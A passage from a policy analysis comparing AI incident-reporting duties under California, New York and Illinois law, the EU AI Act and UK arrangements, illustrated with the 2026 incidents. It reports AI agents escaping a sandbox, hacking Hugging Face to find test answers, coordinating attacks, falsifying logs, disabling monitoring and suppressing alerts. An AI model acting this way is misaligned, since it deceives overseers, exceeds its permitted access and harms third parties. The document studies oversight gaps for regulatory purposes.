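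The fourth category can apply before anyone gets hurt, but the developer must judge whether the risk has "materially" increased. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe. It then finds the model editing its own activity log to hide skipped safety checks, and raises its estimate to 2 in 10,000. The statute does not explain whether "materially" refers to the relative increase, which is a doubling, or the absolute increase, which is only 1 in 10,000. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this a judgement that "a developer cannot make with confidence". The developer also makes it in private, so if it decides that the increase was immaterial, officials will probably hear about the log only from a whistleblower.

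The model must also have deceived its developer, so deceiving only a customer does not count. An executive order already directs California officials to recommend a new definition.

### The EU's borrowed definition

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" has a different weakness, because legislators wrote it for AI systems rather than models. Under the AI Act, a *model* is essentially a set of weights, and a *system* is a product that puts a model to use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses a GPT model. The first drafts of the Act covered only systems. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added rules that require developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but they did not rewrite the definition.

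A serious incident is therefore still an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cyberattacks are not on the list. LawAI points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a hacked company's losses may not count as harm to property. On a literal reading, an AI model could break into a company's servers and copy its files without causing a serious incident.

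The Commission has stretched the definition to deal with this. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), as quoted by LawAI, treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Code does the same and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems, which Sidhu and colleagues list as 2, 10 and 15 days, include no equivalent category. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on those systems (European Commission, 2025) did not settle the matter, because it excluded reports about general-purpose models.

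Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but there are good arguments for the Commission's reading. Recital 115, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model", so legislators evidently expected models to cause such incidents. They also wanted the AI Office to learn about dangers in time to act, and a rule that left out most cyberattacks would not achieve that. A signatory that ignored the five-day deadline would be breaking its own commitment. But a company that had not signed the Code would have a credible defence if the Commission tried to fine it for failing to report a hack.

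It is also unclear whether a "breach related to the model" includes attacks that the model carries out. LawAI argues that it does. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, in which the model is the intruder, and the Code calls for a report when the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a breach. This seems to me the right reading of the Code, though it leaves open how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

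Each of the two definitions covers events that the other leaves out. The events below are hypothetical, and each involves a model above every compute threshold.

| Event | The three states | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No report | 5 days |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers and does $20 million of damage | No report, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk | 5 days, on the Commission's reading |
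| A model's error does lasting damage to a power grid, at a cost of $200 million | No report | 2 days |
| A criminal uses a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that kills five people | No report | 10 days |
| An agent escapes its operator's control, and a worker sprains a wrist | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | Probably no report, because the harm is not serious |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors, and no harm follows | Report if the developer judges that catastrophic risk materially increased | No clear duty |

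The EU covers more of these events overall, but the states cover more in the last two rows. Incident reports under the Code are meant to include data on near misses, meaning serious incidents that could have happened but did not, but only as background to an incident that did happen.

### Stolen weights, hour by hour

The developer from the opening example has a model on sale in Europe and the United States in March 2027, when all four regimes will be in force. At hour 0, a security engineer notices a large overnight transfer from the server that stores the model's weights. By hour 6, the logs make it reasonably likely that an intruder copied the weights. At hour 30, the team confirms it. Nobody has been hurt.

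Under the Code, unauthorised access to the weights counts as exfiltration, even without a transfer. The safer reading is that the five days run from hour 6, when suspicion became reasonable, so the first report is due by hour 126. A developer that counted from hour 30 would file by hour 150, and the AI Office could treat the report as a day late.

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The developer cannot get the weights back, but the Code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the related systemic risks. If that takes until day 40, the developer must send one update around day 33 and its final report by day 100.

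California, New York and Illinois get no report as long as the theft injures nobody. Suppose that on day 45 criminals use the stolen model to sabotage a factory and a worker is injured. The theft is now a critical safety incident because it has resulted in bodily injury. If the developer connects the injury to the theft that day, its reports to New York and Illinois are due on day 48 and its report to California on day 60. The AI Office will have known about the theft for about six weeks.

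The developer may never connect the injury to its stolen model, because the criminals run the model on their own computers and the developer gets no logs that would show the link. A rule that requires a report only after an injury therefore works especially badly for stolen weights.

### An injury, hour by hour

In the second case, an agent built on the same model runs the conveyor belts in a Rotterdam warehouse. An operator tells it to stop, but it keeps the belts running, and one crushes a technician's arm. The state definitions do not restrict where an injury happens, so as written they cover an accident in the Netherlands.

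| Hour | What happens | Report that becomes due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The belt injures the technician | None yet, because the developer does not know |
| 3 | The warehouse tells the developer that its model was running the belt | AI Office, by hour 363 (15 days) |
| 6 | Logs show that the agent received the stop command and worked around it | New York and Illinois, by hour 78 (72 hours) |
| 10 | Engineers find the same agent running in other warehouses and cannot yet rule out another injury | An appropriate authority, by hour 34 (24 hours) |
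| 50 | The investigation confirms a loss of control | California, by hour 410 (15 days), or by hour 366 if hour 6 counts as the discovery |

If the technician dies at hour 90, the EU deadline becomes hour 243, 10 days after hour 3. The developer then has 153 hours left to file instead of 273. The state deadlines do not change, because an injury was already enough to trigger them.

The duty to report to the states depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which none of the three laws defines. If the agent had mistaken the command for one meant for another belt, the developer might call the accident an ordinary malfunction and not report it to the states. The EU's definition covers malfunctions, so the developer would still have to report the accident to the AI Office.

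### What the reports contain

The report to California about the warehouse incident could be one paragraph long. On its form, California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. New York and Illinois ask for the same information. A developer that learns more later may amend its report in any of the three states but does not have to, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

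The developer's first report to the AI Office covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to officials. If the developer lacks any of this information, it records what is missing. The final report adds patterns from earlier monitoring and a root cause analysis, which includes the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. In the warehouse case, the final report should explain why the agent worked around the stop command and state whether the agent had nearly injured someone before.

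The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. One would expect a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last, act legal remarks.

A developer can complete the short state form within 72 hours without guessing at the cause of an incident, but officials may never learn the cause. Officials in New York and Illinois will learn of the warehouse incident sooner than those in Brussels, but will know less about it afterwards unless the developer volunteers more.

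### Who else can read them

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. California and Illinois may share them with their own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. In Illinois, the capital letter in "State agencies" suggests that the term covers only Illinois's own agencies. LawAI thinks California has only an arguable basis for sharing reports with other states, and finds no permission to warn other developers who might have the same weakness.

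New York's office has more freedom because it can choose to send a report to "other governmental entities", which, read literally, includes Cal OES and perhaps the AI Office. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing, whereas New York officials may choose whether to consider them. The AI Office is bound by the Act's confidentiality rules, but they allow it to share some information with American regulators.

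No state has to ask on its form which other offices have received the same report. An Illinois official therefore may not know whether New York is already investigating, which makes officials more likely to shirk their own investigations.

The public gets much less information. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's and Illinois's follow in 2028 and 2029. All three states' summaries will describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form, though New York's and Illinois's will also cover other safety developments and any legal changes officials recommend. If California received two reports in a year, it would struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies sent them.

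### Privacy, cybersecurity and investors

Other laws may require reports about the same event. If the intruder who took the weights also copied European users' conversations, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the developer to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A team that discovered the copying at hour 30 would have until hour 102. California requires companies to notify residents whose personal data has been stolen within 30 days.

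A developer that also sells cloud computing may fall under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. A company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. New York's AI office could therefore learn about stolen model weights from a shareholder filing without receiving a report under the state's own AI law.

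The EU has already reduced one such overlap. Banks and other financial firms report major technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that these firms must file an additional report under the AI Act only when an incident involving their high-risk AI system harms fundamental rights. The exception does not cover the developer of a general-purpose model that a bank uses.

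In November 2025, the Commission proposed a wider remedy, a single entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency where companies could file reports under several laws at once. The bill was separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026, and it gave the agency about 18 months after adoption to get the system running. Even if the EU adopted the bill in December 2026, the agency would have until about the middle of 2028. The entry point would combine data protection and cybersecurity reports, among others, but the proposal did not include the AI Act's reports on models, so our developer would still file those separately with the AI Office.

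### Whether the deadlines conflict

Deadlines conflict only if no filing time satisfies all of them. Suppose that regime i's clock starts at hour s_i and allows d_i hours. A report filed with every regime at hour t meets every deadline as long as

t ≤ min(s_i + d_i).

Several reporting deadlines can apply to one incident, but they do not conflict. Each rule sets a latest time for filing and none sets an earliest, so a report sent to every recipient by the earliest deadline meets them all. In the warehouse case, leaving aside the 24-hour warning, the deadlines fall at hours 78, 78, 363 and 410, so a report sent everywhere by hour 78 is on time.

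A developer could also use one text for every first report if it included the EU's seven items, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer would still have to send it to Cal OES, New York's office, two offices in Illinois and the AI Office, because none of them accepts a report to another in place of its own. This duplication adds fairly little work. The EU's root-cause analysis takes far more, and no state asks for it.

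But filing everything at the earliest deadline could give five offices the same wrong account, because the developer may still be mistaken about the cause at hour 78. The state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake should not lead to a penalty. A cautious lawyer may still prefer to send New York and Illinois the bare minimum and keep the fuller account for Brussels.

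A request for secrecy could cause a more direct conflict. Suppose the FBI is watching the thieves and asks the developer to tell nobody for two weeks. US securities rules let a company delay its public filing if the attorney general finds that publication would endanger national security or public safety. The Code allows exceptions to its deadlines in "exceptional circumstances". The reporting sections of the three state laws have no such exception, so if the theft had injured someone, the developer could not both keep quiet and file on time in New York and Illinois. The reports are confidential, so the FBI should be less worried about them, but the developer would need the FBI's agreement before the 72 hours ran out.

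## What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but California officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are a first chance to check the three views of overlapping regulation against real events.

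### The Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, because it was measuring how well they could hack. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

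The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where other agents had left notes, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November.

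Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July.

LawAI reports that an internal model, which OpenAI described as "not intended for public release", caused most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the agents had escaped but before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Press accounts differ on whether two or three models were involved. Besides the AI Office, OpenAI told law enforcement and unnamed "other government authorities" about the incident, a spokesperson said to Bloomberg.

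### How EU law came to apply

The duty to report this breach depends on the Commission's wider reading of "serious incident", which OpenAI accepted when it signed the Code. LawAI thinks the breach was serious enough to qualify because the agents defeated the controls that isolated them, acted in large numbers and falsified records.

It is less certain that the Act covered the models, because OpenAI never meant to sell the one that did most of the attacking. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that the report then had to describe every model that played a significant role, including the internal one. If OpenAI had run the test with the internal model alone, or delayed Sol's release until the autumn, it would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting.

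Even so, this case supports the argument for having several regimes, because one required a report where another did not. The benefit was fairly small, since both companies announced the breach within a week and officials in Brussels could have read about it in the news. The EU's rules add the root cause analysis in the final report and the right to ask more questions afterwards.

Supporters of a single set of rules can cite the same case. The AI Office would still have received its report if the EU's rules had applied worldwide, but OpenAI might have had no duty to tell any government if California's had. The breach is therefore better evidence about which definition to adopt than about how many regimes to have.

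### Why California's law did not apply

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The clearest reason is that the law requires a death or injury for a loss of control, and there was neither. The damage to Hugging Face also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

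A second possible reason is that the models were trained with less than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that the threshold had kept the breach outside the law, but LawAI says public data does not confirm whether the internal model's training fell below it. McCandlish works for a competitor and may not know OpenAI's figures, so LawAI's caution seems safer. Sol's compute also matters, because a single frontier model among the attackers would have met this part of the definition.

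The two reasons require different amendments. If legislators removed only the injury requirement and the internal model fell below 10^26 FLOP, the next attack by such a model could still go unreported. If they only lowered the compute threshold, the Hugging Face breach would still fall outside the loss-of-control category.

Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion applies only to the category of incident in which a model deceives its developer, and only when the test was designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and agents that falsified their logs were deceiving OpenAI in a way the test was not designed to provoke.

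This category might therefore have required a report, if the models were large enough and the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". There is a good argument that it did. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and attacked a company without human oversight, and both are on the state's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that it had removed the usual safeguards, so the episode revealed little about the risk from its ordinary products. It is unclear from Snow's brief statement which view his office took, or whether it considered the question.

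A later incident fits the category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exclusion for evaluations is harder to invoke for agents in internal use. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents had deceived it and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

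Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, which might have helped prevent the attack. But it used the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 FLOP, so if the breach fell outside SB 53 because of compute, SB 1047 might not have covered it either.

### Whether New York or Illinois would have caught it

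If the New York and Illinois laws had already been in force in July, they would have excluded the breach for the same reasons California's law did, because they use its definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident. Their 72-hour reporting deadlines would not have applied, since OpenAI would not have had to report the breach in any of the three states.

The answer could differ only for the deception category. The reporting period starts earlier under both laws than in California, so OpenAI would have been less able to wait until it was certain what the falsified logs meant. It would still have had to accept that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

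The same lawyers would probably have made that judgement once for all three states. Suppose there was a 25% chance they would decide the breach qualified. If three people had decided independently, one for each state and each with that same 25% chance, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. With one decision for all three states, it stays at 25%, and the two extra laws only add copies of the report.

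A report would not have reached the states much before OpenAI told the public on 21 July, either. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents between 16 and 21 July, its reports would have been due between 19 and 24 July in New York and Illinois, and between 31 July and 5 August in California.

An earlier warning would have been far more useful. Mission Local reports that OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and the Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. None of the four binding regimes clearly requires a report when a model has escaped but not yet harmed anyone. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use might have included some sign of the problem, but LawAI points out that a developer can disclose less in them by assessing those risks less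 thoroughly.

The states differ on the provisions that might have helped. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and an Illinois audit might have found this if the policies were part of the company's framework. New York's office might add a reporting duty by rule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal that accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so Hugging Face could have sent one.

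### The other incidents

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of the 2026 incidents. The others test different parts of the rules, and there is much less public information about what the companies told regulators.

| Incident | Authorities known to have been told | What it mainly illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | AI Office; law enforcement | Added coverage from the EU, and a gap shared by the three states |
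| RubyGems, May (OpenAI) | OpenAI did not tell the AI Office | Company discretion |
| A German website, May (OpenAI) | Not clear | A gap shared by the three states, and possibly an EU gap |
| Australian Medicare portal, June (OpenAI) | Australian government, in September | A missing regime |
| Three companies, May (Google) | Not clear | Company discretion |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Not clear | Company discretion |
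| One company (Meta) | Not clear | Company discretion |

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download shared code for the Ruby language. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the reporting duty may partly explain the decision.

OpenAI could defend its choice not to report. Publishing a harmful package is not obviously a breach of anyone's system, and the Code does not require a report for a near miss. But a supervisor of dangerous models would want to know that a company's own agents had tried to steal passwords from strangers. The definition was loose enough for OpenAI to decide either way, and officials had little chance to disagree because they did not know about the incident.

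Publicity may explain the difference between the two cases better than the law does. Hugging Face had already announced the July breach, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The Commission also could not fine a developer until 2 August, after both incidents. A company that does not disclose a similar incident now takes a greater risk, so the RubyGems case may not predict well what developers will do in future.

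The German case came to light when Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover it. The duty under the EU AI Act depends on whether the model was on the European market, so an attack on a European website may not be enough to involve the AI Office. If only internal models were involved, the attack could have fallen outside the Act even though it happened in the EU.

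On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The government learned of the breach in September, at least 75 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to notify the government, and made the incident public after a call with its chief executive, Sam Altman.

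None of the regimes discussed here gave Australia a right to be told about the breach. Their rules send reports to government offices in Europe and the United States, not to a model's victims. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. Australia would not have been helped by more American states adopting California's law, but an Australian statute might have helped. Even then, a reporting deadline normally runs from discovery, so if OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old records in the summer, much of the delay would have been lawful.

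### One contractor, three companies

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. Meta disclosed a hack of one company about a week later. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

None of these events triggered California's law. It is unclear whether the AI Office heard about them, and its confidentiality rules could explain its silence. A regulator would have the weakest case against Meta, which has not signed the Code and could argue that the Act does not require it to report a hack. The public depended on the companies and one newspaper to disclose the events.

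The three cases also share a cause. The startup Irregular was running the tests for all three developers. Its spokesperson said that Meta's incident involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

An official who had all three reports could have quickly noticed the shared contractor and asked which other developers used it. If Google had reported to one state, Anthropic to another and Meta to Brussels, each office would have seen what looked like an isolated mistake. Several offices that each held all the reports would do as well as one, but they would do better only if somebody in each office compared the reports. Even then, Cal OES has no clear power to warn the other developers.

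### The official response

Officials competed to respond that summer instead of waiting for other governments to act, so the summer was not strong evidence of shirking. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had ordered OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. In their letter, described in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they said the company might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accused OpenAI of failing to test its technology responsibly, though neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a frontier AI law.

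This is evidence against the theory that shared problems go unattended, though perhaps only for famous ones. An attorney general who pursued OpenAI in August could expect headlines, but there was no similar rush to act over RubyGems in May.

California first moved to protect its own computers. On 10 August, the Governor of California (2026) directed agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program and appoint an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency. These measures may limit the damage from the next attack, but they do not help officials find out about it.

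The hearing on the breach took place the same day. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If some models still fell below those thresholds in July, the compute test may have mattered more than Cal OES's public statements suggest.

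On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert's view that stricter rules might also hold back competitors with less money. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost". The gap in the law exists regardless of OpenAI's motives for pointing it out.

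On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control such as the Hugging Face breach. His order also revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the shutdown requirement, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The preamble to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents defeating companies' security protocols and to individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. It also notes that he had signed a law that month to certify independent organisations that review AI models.

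*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight that California released on 18 November. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that, at the start of December, Newsom was planning another order to let agencies prepare for new AI rules faster. But an order cannot change SB 53's definition. Until the legislature changes it, a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts about whether OpenAI had to tell Cal OES.

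### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers unlawful.

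The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But Bonta did not need to meet SB 53's definition of an incident or its compute threshold, or show that anyone was injured, to bring the suit, so the general laws covered a gap in the specialised one.

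It also gave the state a way to demand information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during an investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. California's incident form would have required only a short description of each qualifying event.

Subpoenas also have limits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it hides information. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

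The best known of those independent reports came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the breach. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but only an official with legal powers could insist on asking what the company knew in May. A court case may eventually answer that, but probably much later than a regulator would want.

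LawAI thinks such attacks could plausibly also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but courts would first have to decide whose intent counts when an agent breaks in without instructions. LawAI would like prosecutors to test this argument and Congress to amend the law.

### How far seven cases go

Seven incidents are too few to measure how well any regime works, and they are not independent, since four involve OpenAI and the other three involve one contractor. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force for any of them, so conclusions about those two laws rest on their definitions. The definitions are good evidence of what the laws cover but don't show how hard officials will work to enforce them.

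The public knows whether OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in only two cases, and OpenAI did so in one of them. If these were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such incidents that developers report would run from about 1% to 99%.

These incidents are also far from a random sample, because they became known when a victim noticed, a journalist asked or a company chose to speak. OpenAI admitted to 80 or more losses of control, and its four cases in the table make up at most 5% of that total, even if all four were included in it. Many of the rest may have been trivial. Other developers may have similar lists, and no law requires them to publish one.

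Cal OES's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, should give a little more information. Even a count of zero critical safety incidents for 2026 would show that no developer had filed a report that Cal OES accepted as qualifying, in a year when agents hacked outside companies, falsified their logs and switched off their own monitoring.

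## UK arrangements and voluntary commitments beside binding law

The United Kingdom employs more than a hundred specialists to study frontier models, but no British law lets them demand access to one. AI companies have also publicly promised to do things that no government requires. These voluntary arrangements can cover models and dangers that the statutes leave out. But a company can withdraw from them whenever it wants, and legislators who rely on them may delay writing a law.

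### How the AI Security Institute gets access to models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its main job is to test new models before and after release, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

AISI lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities. Companies benefit from taking part because they get expert testing, and a favourable result may reassure customers and ministers. But they can refuse. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without giving AISI access first.

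AISI does not need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI and its American counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI can also choose which models to test based on their capabilities. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP falls below the US states' compute threshold however dangerous it is, but AISI can test it if the developer cooperates.

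No statute sets out what AISI must publish, but it has criticised companies that cooperate with it. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The public cannot see how often companies refuse AISI's requests for models. If AISI asked for twenty models, received fifteen and published results on ten, outsiders would know only about the ten.

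AISI has also caused an incident. During a routine cyber test in the summer of 2026, agents it was running took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and begun to tighten its controls. AISI is like Sagan's extra engine, which can keep the plane flying but can also catch fire. The state laws could not have required AISI to report the incident, because their reporting duties fall only on developers.

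### The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported how three OpenAI models had performed against AISI's hardest simulated company network. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

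GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be alarming.

The test conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

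Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI launched the model within about a week of those tests, and AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch. The four days of testing were much shorter than the twenty business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators, although AISI may have had access to the model for longer than this one test.

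### Who can act on a finding

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber capability, and AISI's results supported that rating. The NCSC then told British organisations to reassess their defences, which it could do without any power over OpenAI.

If OpenAI had given the model a lower rating, AISI could have objected, but no British regulator could have delayed the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. It also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

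The European Commission can restrict a model's access to its market, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. The UK government therefore has the larger group of experts but lacks the Commission's power to restrict market access. The AI Office can read whatever AISI publishes, but AISI has no duty to share unpublished material with it.

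Test results from the UK's AISI could also have legal effects in California. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. A developer might include the same promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, then rate a new model one level lower and continue developing it. If AISI's tests then indicated that the model was at the Critical level, California's Attorney General could cite them as evidence that the developer had broken its framework.

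AISI can also raise concerns directly with the prime minister. It wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. Britain has no frontier AI law that he could use to respond to the warning.

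### British law in December 2026

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Rough reports that it had not introduced a bill for this by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers some powers to make AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them by then.

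The summer's incidents increased the pressure. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach. That month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

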